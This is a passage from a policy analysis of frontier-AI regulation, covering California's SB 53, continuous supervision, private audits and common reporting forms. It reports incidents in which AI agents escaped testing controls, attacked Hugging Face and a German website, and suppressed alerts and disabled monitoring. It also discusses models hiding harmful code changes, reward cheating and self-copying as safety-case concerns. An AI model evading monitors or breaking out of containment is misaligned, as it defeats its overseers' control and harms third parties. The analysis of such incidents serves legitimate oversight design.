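SB 53 also did not cover break-outs at Anthropic and Meta, or an OpenAI incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Confidentiality makes compliance hard for outsiders to check. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exclusion for tests looks less relevant here because the agents were already in use. Whether OpenAI told the state is not public, and the state's first annual summary will be anonymised.

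The first year also showed how little SB 53 does to check companies' assurances. The attorney general now alleges that OpenAI told the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on the allegation. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about the management of catastrophic risk, but it gives no official the job of looking for them. The outside investigation did not do that job either, because OpenAI limited it to 18 days of activity and the researchers agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

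Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted part of this problem in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It said that without outside verification, the state would probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It added that a company could lawfully publish a framework that amounted to doing almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger levels. The law at least makes such changes visible when they involve a company's framework.

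*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get the power to verify what the companies say. The statute itself has few provisions for verification and relies on incident reports, insiders and the threat of a lawsuit. The report does not call the law sufficient. It urges California to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

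Defenders can reply that the July failure came from a narrow definition, which lawmakers can widen without hiring examiners. In August, OpenAI asked for the law to cover models in training or evaluation, and incidents in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena, two legal scholars, also concluded that the incident showed a need for better rules on sharing information. Newsom's office says the state designed SB 53 to be updated, and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED after the attack that he still thought it was strong. Published frameworks may also become more useful over time, because a court can compare what a company did with what it promised.

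A wider definition would probably have produced a report in July, since OpenAI was willing to disclose the attack anyway. It would help less when a developer doesn't notice what its models are doing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests, and SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. An examiner could have tested OpenAI's monitoring beforehand, although there is no way to know whether an occasional visit would have found the weakness.

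The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws no longer seem content with reports alone. In September, Wiener and his counterparts from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree on a safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. California also passed laws that month on who may carry out AI audits, but it still does not require any developer to commission one.

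### Capture and the patchwork of state laws

Opponents of a dedicated regulator worry that the largest companies would write its rules. Jacobs (2025) reported in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that when Newsom signed SB 53, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law's approach could slow innovation and concentrate the market further. Compliance costs are a greater burden for a start-up than for a large company, and a regulator that oversees few companies depends on them for information and expertise.

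OpenAI's behaviour lends this some support. The company endorsed the Illinois law, and on the day the Illinois House passed the bill it released a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements. Companies can also influence what a regulator treats as urgent. Klonick (2026) argued in Lawfare that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face attack was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Staff also move between the few institutions involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and contributed to Carnegie's, now works at Anthropic, and another Carnegie contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

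The same evidence makes regulatory capture a weak reason to prefer reports to examinations. California's legislators worked with the major companies on SB 53 and narrowed it to meet some of their concerns, so companies can influence disclosure rules too. OpenAI also fought hard against SB 1047, the stricter bill, which large developers should have welcomed if they wanted heavy regulation to keep rivals out. SB 53's thresholds protect most start-ups for now, but the expected growth in the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will weaken that protection.

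A related complaint is about who should make the rules. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (November 2026) calls for light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns, which leaves room for national reporting. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* is more hostile, treating frontier-model rules as misguided mandates spreading from state to state.

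The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* argues that the audits in Illinois would give inconsistent and even meaningless results without a trusted method of evaluation. Public examiners would have the same problem. It would be smaller for a regulator that asked for facts, such as whether an incident had happened.

### Competition, liability and existing law

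Competition could reward safe developers if customers preferred them, but customers would need reliable information to tell which developers were safe, which is an argument for common reports. Competition can also discourage caution when a careful company fears losing ground. A Google DeepMind employee who had signed a letter calling for a slower pace said that only the leaders were in a position to slow down, and asked whether xAI, a competing developer, would ever do so voluntarily.

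Liability is a more serious alternative, because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes and leaves the choice of safeguards to the people who know the technology best. Suppose a developer can remove a 1% chance of a $200 billion accident by spending $1 billion. If it had to pay for all the damage, its expected liability would be $2 billion, so the safeguards would be worth buying. If it would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its expected liability would be only $500 million, and it would save money by taking the risk. Liability therefore works best for accidents a company could afford to pay for, while SB 53 targets much larger ones. Liability also requires victims to know who harmed them, and Hugging Face found that out from OpenAI.

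California is testing how far existing law can go. Attorney General Rob Bonta formally began investigating OpenAI in September, served a subpoena around the end of the month and sued on 16 November. The claims described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) rest on public nuisance and a general law against unfair business practices, so they do not need a statute written for AI. Bonta wants a court to order better monitoring, secure test environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

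If Bonta wins, a court could impose changes that the Office of Emergency Services has no power to order. But the state sued four months after an attack that OpenAI had already made public, and says it still lacked basic facts. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The attorney general's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. Unlike a bank examiner's questions, a subpoena comes only after something has made the state suspicious, and the company can contest it or delay answering.

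## The case for continuous supervision and the case for private auditors

California had to subpoena OpenAI to learn more about what its agents had done. A public official assigned to the company, with standing access to its records and staff, could have asked in July. Supporters of continuous supervision want such officials at every frontier developer, because they think a regulator that reads reports and examines a few runs will learn of problems too late. Supporters of private auditors also want the companies inspected, but they doubt that governments can hire the experts or move fast enough, and would give most of the work to independent organisations. Bills before Congress draw on both ideas, though none had become law by early December 2026.

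### Why occasional examinations might not be enough

Under continuous supervision, a fixed team of officials follows each company. In 2014, for example, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. The team may work in the company's offices, as inspectors at American nuclear plants and some OCC examiners do, or elsewhere, as British bank supervisors tend to.

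The case for continuous supervision starts with the risk that developers will game scheduled reports. A developer that knows the questions and the due date can prepare good answers without becoming any safer. It might run its safety tests just before the report is due and neglect them for the rest of the year. Preparing for a supervisor who may ask about anything on any day would be harder. Banks have a long record of gaming their regulators, but it is less clear that AI companies will do the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees an early sign of gaming at Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own. Gaming is a stronger objection to reports alone than to reports with examinations, since visiting examiners can also ask unexpected questions.

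AI companies are also hard to understand from outside because they are large, they organise their work in different ways, and even their own engineers understand the technology poorly. An examiner may spend much of a short visit learning which internal systems exist. A permanent team would already know, and would be more likely to notice when a manager stopped sharing test results.

Timing is probably the biggest problem for a regulator that relies on sampling. Developers concentrate their safety tests around releases, but a model that does AI research inside the company could spoil the training of its successors or copy itself to outside computers before any release. If examiners visit once a year and faults appear at random times, a fault will have existed for six months on average by the next visit.

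On-site supervisors could still miss a fast-moving failure. A team of public supervisors stationed at OpenAI in July would have depended on the same monitoring that was slow to reveal the attack on Hugging Face. But the team would have had many more chances than an annual examiner to question that monitoring beforehand.

Because continuous supervision is expensive, its supporters reserve it for industries with very damaging accidents and few companies. In their view, only nuclear power and finance have it in full. The United States has 54 nuclear plants, while only three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI. If more companies catch up, the regulator may need to sort them into tiers and assign permanent teams only to those in the top tier.

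The comparison has weaknesses. Nuclear plants may have resident inspectors partly because nuclear accidents frighten the public, rather than because residency works best. Nuclear and bank supervisors also have accepted measures of danger, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, and nobody has an equivalent for AI. Supporters reply that flexible supervision suits such an unsettled field better than fixed rules. That is fair, but a supervisor would still have little to cite when a company insists that its model is safe.

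Supporters also admit that continuous supervision makes regulatory capture worse. Supervisors meet the company's staff constantly and may gradually come to share their views. Much of what supervisors learn stays secret, so outsiders can hardly tell whether supervisors are too lenient. Wills lists countermeasures, including moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. He also suggests more "horizontal" examinations, which study one issue at several companies at once. Common reports would make these examinations much easier.

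Continuous supervision also depends on reports. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They also periodically review a particular subject in depth. The Federal Reserve mainly checks whether a bank manages its own risks well, and examines the underlying data when a question is especially important or the bank's account looks inadequate. Supporters of sampling and supporters of continuous supervision therefore disagree mostly about how often regulators should receive information, and whether someone should follow every developer between reviews.

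### Who would sit inside the companies

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposed a government-run version of continuous supervision in a September 2026 newspaper article. Congress would create an AI supervision office, which would assign a team of supervisors to each frontier developer from the first stages of a model's design. Like bank supervisors, they would judge how well managers control risk and could compel the company to correct failings. The office would rotate its chief examiners after three years, instead of the five the OCC allows, because AI changes so fast.

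Hughes also wants stress tests. Every year the largest American banks must show that they could survive a severe recession. He says the Federal Reserve keeps the scenarios secret so that banks cannot rehearse. An AI developer would face an emergency scenario it had not seen in advance, such as a system taking control of a power grid or payment network, and its staff would have to show that they could override the system or shut it down. Keeping the scenario secret is a good way to guard against gaming, and it doesn't require permanent supervisors, because visiting examiners could bring the scenario with them. Hughes concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes identified dangers and then failed to act.

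He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed a private version. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work for the government and can order changes. The outside evaluators could not order changes, and the company could withdraw their access. OpenAI made a similar commitment, although Zvi finds that the companies have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised.

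At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation. He proposed five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes:

- Developers would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as for its release.
- A government agency, or a third party approved by the government, would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
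- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
- Models at certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop the training or use of those that did not.

The waiting period would ease the timing problem. With annual visits, a fault might go undiscovered for six months, and in that time the model could help build its successor. If the law held the model back for 60 to 90 days, examiners could examine it in that time without keeping a permanent team at the company. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would probably be too short for an examination that takes some weeks.

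Anthropic has asked for less in its own legislative proposals. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before the House, and might even make it harder to prevent a dangerous release. Amodei's November principles are considerably tougher than the draft as Hashim describes it, but they are an outline, and the power to block a model will depend on the legal text.

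The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published it as a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028.

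### What a private auditor could establish

Companies already show confidential information to outsiders such as financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for AI safety and security. They argue that published information is not enough to judge whether a developer is safe, because many of the relevant details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor could study those details and publish a conclusion for customers, investors and insurers to use. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid relying entirely on governments to have enough expertise and staff and to adapt quickly enough.

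The auditors proposed in the paper would assess whole companies, including how they use their models internally, their information security and how their managers make safety decisions. A test of one model could miss a danger that comes from how the company uses it. Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger role for outside assessors.

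The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an audit can establish. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information, take less on trust and consider risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 they would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

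The smallest developer in the invented case reported half its true compute. An auditor at AAL-1 might accept the figure. One at AAL-2 would be more likely to ask for the logs and find the mistake, but could still be fooled if the company had falsified the logs too. Public examiners would have the same technical difficulty, but they have the advantage that a law can give them a right to the evidence and penalise the company for misleading them.

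An audit can also go out of date within days, since developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management, at intervals. They would also return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring in between. A private audit programme like this could be nearly as continuous as public supervision.

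The paper's recommendations aim largely to create a market for audits and maintain their quality. Governments would require audits when they buy AI systems, and decide on insurers' requests to exclude particular AI risks from cover. Auditors would need accreditation, and those who followed good practice would have some legal protection. An "auditor of auditors" would resemble the PCAOB, the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want funding for independent checks on audit quality, and for research and trials to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible.

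American developers may have outside auditors before Congress acts. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as relying largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

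Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in a September letter asking Senate leaders for independent, mandatory audits against safety standards set by the government. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. Outsiders would learn more from audits against a public standard than from audits against a company's own promises.

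### Independent evaluation in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. As introduced, the bill gave private bodies two jobs, according to a commentator's newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers would publish a safety framework, and an independent auditor would check every year whether they had followed it. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including the risk from internal use.

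The second job, judging whether the framework is any good, matters more because a company can follow a framework that requires very little, as critics of SB 53 have pointed out. But this requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A developer that had spent $9 billion would therefore need someone to check whether it followed its framework, but not whether the framework was adequate.

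The Commerce Department would license the verification organisations through a new Under Secretary for AI Security. Every year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine whether there were enough of them, whether new ones could enter the market, and whether they were independent. Amuse on X warns that a handful of licensed organisations could become a bottleneck, leaving new developers to wait months for an appointment. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs House work on AI, has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

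Trahan had revised the bill by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version would create a Commerce Department regulator to set up evaluations of advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would probably have to justify each decision to block a model on the facts of that case. The July version would have overridden some state laws, but the revised one leaves stronger state laws in place, so Illinois could keep its annual audits.

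### When the company pays its auditor

Hughes objects that the FRONTIER Act would let companies hire their own evaluators. He compares these evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and gave top ratings to many that later failed. An AI auditor might feel even more pressure because it has so few possible clients. If there are five frontier developers, an auditor that loses one for being too strict loses a fifth of them. A company can also restrict an auditor's work without influencing its conclusion, as OpenAI did with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

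As remedies, Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The July FRONTIER Act relied on conflict-of-interest rules and federal licences. A licence can keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer could still pick the most accommodating of those that qualify, unless a regulator assigned auditors to companies.

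Another remedy is to have the government run the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. The commentary also shows how a public evaluator can be weak. It reviews a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff.

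### A private regulator modelled on FINRA

In a third arrangement, the whole industry pays for private oversight. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by American securities brokers, that writes and enforces rules for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for frontier AI. Developers would fund it, and a board with an independent majority would run it.

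TechCentral reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deceptive behaviour. Once its tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the idea, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Amodei preferred a federal agency with its own power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that standards without penalties are only suggestions. He also thought a process limited to the companies could let governments look as though they were acting.

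*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a more detailed design. Every company with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP would have to follow the body's rules, and a public supervisor, built from part of CAISI, would control the threshold. Foreign developers would have to comply but would have no vote. The body's staff would audit developers' practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and models would have to pass safety tests even before internal use. A company could appeal against a decision to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

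Thomas addresses the conflict of interest mainly through the body's funding and the make-up of its board. The body would collect a levy from providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no developer could threaten to take its business elsewhere. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three; at FINRA the split is 12 to 10. After the first appointments, though, an independent candidate would need majority support from both groups. The developers' representatives could therefore block the people meant to restrain them, which seems a large concession to make for members the industry respects.

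The public supervisor would be the main protection against a lenient private body. It would approve the body's rules, could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write its own if the response was inadequate. It could also punish the body for failing to enforce the rules. These powers would work only if the supervisor had enough expertise to recognise a weak rule, so the government would still need to hire some experts under the private design.

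Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same advantages. But he says a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much. He also thinks a private board would be better protected from politics now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. TechCentral is less confident, because the board would still answer to the US government, which would keep its power to restrict models through export controls.

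According to Thomas, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing in July. The regulator in that plan would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which knows how to oversee private regulators but lacks the expertise to test models for cyber or biological threats.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would, in effect, formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on both models, and Anthropic had to disable them worldwide. TechCentral reports that Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that the company said had no rules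 or protocol. Under a statute, developers could at least know in advance what they had to show.

The regulator would also review every advanced model before release, so it would no longer have to find the dangerous models among the harmless ones. But a licence for release comes too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

None of the three bills will become law easily. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Wiblin thinks, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes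 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Supporters might have to weaken a bill considerably to get that many.

### Where common reports and sampling would fit

Common reports could serve almost any of these designs. Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a comparison of five supervisory regimes, from Swiss money-laundering rules to Indian securities markets. The comparison separates what the law requires of companies from who monitors them. Congress could define the contents of a report now and later change who reads it. Companies could use the same form for Amodei's risk assessments at the start of training and internal use, or for their filings as members of a FINRA-style body.

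Sampling would combine well with private audits. A public regulator could receive an audit of every developer and repeat a few of them, choosing some by lot. If there were five audits a year and the regulator repeated one at random, each would have a one-in-five chance of being checked. The developer would still pay the auditor, but an auditor that was lenient to keep a client would run a greater risk of losing its licence.

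Continuous supervision reduces the need for sampling. A regulator with a permanent team at every frontier developer has no reason to choose companies to visit at random. The team could still select tests and logs at random, because it could not read everything. The regulator could also keep permanent teams at the two or three largest developers and sample the runs of the rest.

A regulator that must approve every model before release has to review them all, so it cannot rely on a sample. It could still sample training runs whose models stay inside the company. A private regulator would rule out public examinations only if Congress gave it the sole right to inspect developers. Thomas would let the public supervisor enforce the rules against developers directly, but he expects it to save its limited resources for major violations.

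## What a common report should contain and when it is due

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their large training runs and computing clusters. The rule never took effect, but it remains the most fully drafted scheme of its kind. It set exact dates and deadlines but left the content of the reports mostly open. Researchers and campaigners have since done more work on what reports should contain, especially about how developers use AI to build AI. They still disagree about whether a report should describe a run, a model or a whole company.

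### The Commerce Department's proposal

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required the department to collect this information. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took on the job and published the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about industries that matter to national defence. The draft rule used only the Act's power to require reports. The Act also lets the government inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, so it might have supported examinations too.

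A training run of more than 10^26 operations would trigger a report. So would a computing cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Working at 40% of its maximum, a cluster of that size would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the second trigger covered companies that could carry out a reportable run that quickly, even if they had not planned one. BIS planned a separate survey, with a threshold of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

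Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and had to list activities planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. The company had 14 days to correct an incomplete notice or incomplete answers, and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this every quarter for the next seven quarters. If it kept training in secret during that time, it would have to lie to the government, because staying silent would also break the rule.

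Suppose the smallest developer in the invented case plans a run for 1 June and lists it in its notice of 15 April. If BIS sends its questions on 1 May, the answers are due on 31 May, the day before training starts. But if the developer decides on 20 April to start a run on 1 May, its next notice is not due until 15 July, and a two-month run would be over by then. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warned of this kind of gap and recommended that BIS be able to ask for extra reports between the quarterly dates, in case of a sudden breakthrough. It also recommended a voluntary channel for individual employees and outsiders.

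The rule would have taken developers little time. BIS estimated that all of them together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. It thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. The estimate did not include the time officials would need to read the answers.

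The BIS rule did not include a common form. BIS's questions had to cover four topics: training activities and how the company protected them, who owned and held the model's weights, the results of red-teaming, and other information about safety or national security. BIS could also ask about anything else, and it did not have to ask every company the same questions. It had already sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, so it would probably have reused many of those questions, but the rule did not guarantee that officials could compare two companies' answers.

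The draft rule was still only a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. A month later, xAI released Grok 3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations. Its training would almost certainly have appeared in a notice if the rule had been in force in October 2024. In September 2026, CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found that American developers still had no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities in their models.

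### Reporting tests and risks

The Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice has more fixed content. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes several of its requirements. Signatories must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. They must list their security measures and justify in detail why they consider the remaining systemic risks acceptable. This covers much of what a regulator needs to know. But one company might describe its security in forty pages and another in four, and a reader could not tell from the length which was safer.

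Test scores can be hard to compare, even though they are numbers, because developers may run the same test differently. Suppose two developers report that their models answered 60% of the questions correctly on the same virology test. The first gave its model one attempt at each question, while the second let its model search the internet and counted the best of ten attempts. The second model may be much weaker than the first.

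*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard that deals with this problem for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. It includes worked examples and a three-page template, so that outsiders can tell whether a developer has given enough detail to judge how rigorous a test was. A regulator could attach such a template to a common report with little effort. Developers could still run different tests, however, so a regulator that wanted to rank their scores would also have to require a few common tests.

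Delaney and colleagues' guide for IAPS focuses on models that developers use internally. It organises the report around two threats, a model misbehaving by itself and an employee or contractor misusing it. For each threat, the developer discusses means, motive and opportunity.

For the model in the invented case that already writes training code, the developer would report under means whether the model is skilled enough to hide a harmful change from reviewers. Under motive, it would report the results of "honeypot" tests, in which a model seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved, and any cases of the model cheating to earn rewards in training. Under opportunity, it would list the systems the model can change and explain who monitors it. The developer would then combine this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use.

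Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on means to weaken first, because models keep becoming more capable. Developers could therefore state on a common form which of the three kinds of argument their safety case mainly relies on. If four of five developers still answered "means", the regulator would know that most of the industry's safety cases might soon become invalid.

Under the guide, developers should also give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they left out any of the evidence it lists. Without those reasons, readers cannot tell an irrelevant test from one the company forgot or preferred not to mention. Details of defences against insiders would go into a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them. When deciding what to publish, companies should also consider that a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

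The guide's test for internal use is more questionable. A developer only has to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This is reasonable for judging one decision by one company, but as public models become more dangerous, an internal model can become more dangerous too and still pass. A regulator should therefore ask for the absolute results as well as the comparison.

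### Reporting how AI builds AI

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that early transparency laws do not focus on indicators of how far AI research is being automated by AI. Almost all public evidence on this automation comes from what companies choose to release.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, is a plan for federal regulation. It would require developers to report every quarter the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous work and the share of those systems' output that a human examines. ARI chose these measures because an outsider could audit them. Developers could submit their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement.

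In October ARI followed this with a separate disclosure proposal. It would require major developers to disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). The proposal came while the SI Force, the White House body working on AI oversight, was shaping the government's relationship with developers, as DiMolfetta notes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

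Imagine that AI agents at one company make 100,000 changes to its code in a quarter, and staff review 2,000 of them, or 2%. The next quarter the agents make 400,000 changes and staff again review 2,000, so the share reviewed falls to 0.5%. A regulator could see this drop if the company reported how many changes were made and how many were reviewed each quarter, but probably would not see it if the company only described its commitment to human oversight.

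The numbers still need careful definitions. Delaney and colleagues also want to know what fraction of software tasks a model can complete in the company's own code. They admit that it is hard to say how to count and weight tasks, or how much human help stops a task from being autonomous. If one company counts a change as reviewed when an employee clicks "approve", and another counts only changes that an employee has read, the first will look more careful. ARI would have developers report whether supervision meets a set test, such as whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess the AI's work properly and can step in before it is used. That test would exclude one-click approval, but officials would have to judge many less obvious cases.

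### The fields of a common report

Combining these drafts gives a form with nine fields. Some would contain figures that officials could compare across all developers in one table, and others would contain mostly explanation.

| Field | What the developer would report | Closest existing version | Comparable between developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company, responsible officer, model, any earlier model it continues, and who holds the weights | Commerce proposal | Yes |
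| Compute | Operations in this run and in total, and how the developer counted them | Commerce proposal | Yes, with common counting rules |
| Data | Main sources, and the share generated by other models | EU summary of training data | Partly |
| Evaluations | Each test, its version, the attempts and tools allowed, and the result | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Only for the same test under the same conditions |
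| Safeguards | Limits on the model, monitoring, and results of attempts to defeat them | Delaney and colleagues | Mostly explanation |
| Security | Protection of weights, and the number of people with access | EU Code of Practice | Access numbers only |
| Internal use | Share of compute used for autonomous work, and share of its output that staff check | ARI | Yes, with common definitions |
| Incidents | What happened, when, and when the developer noticed | State laws | Poorly |
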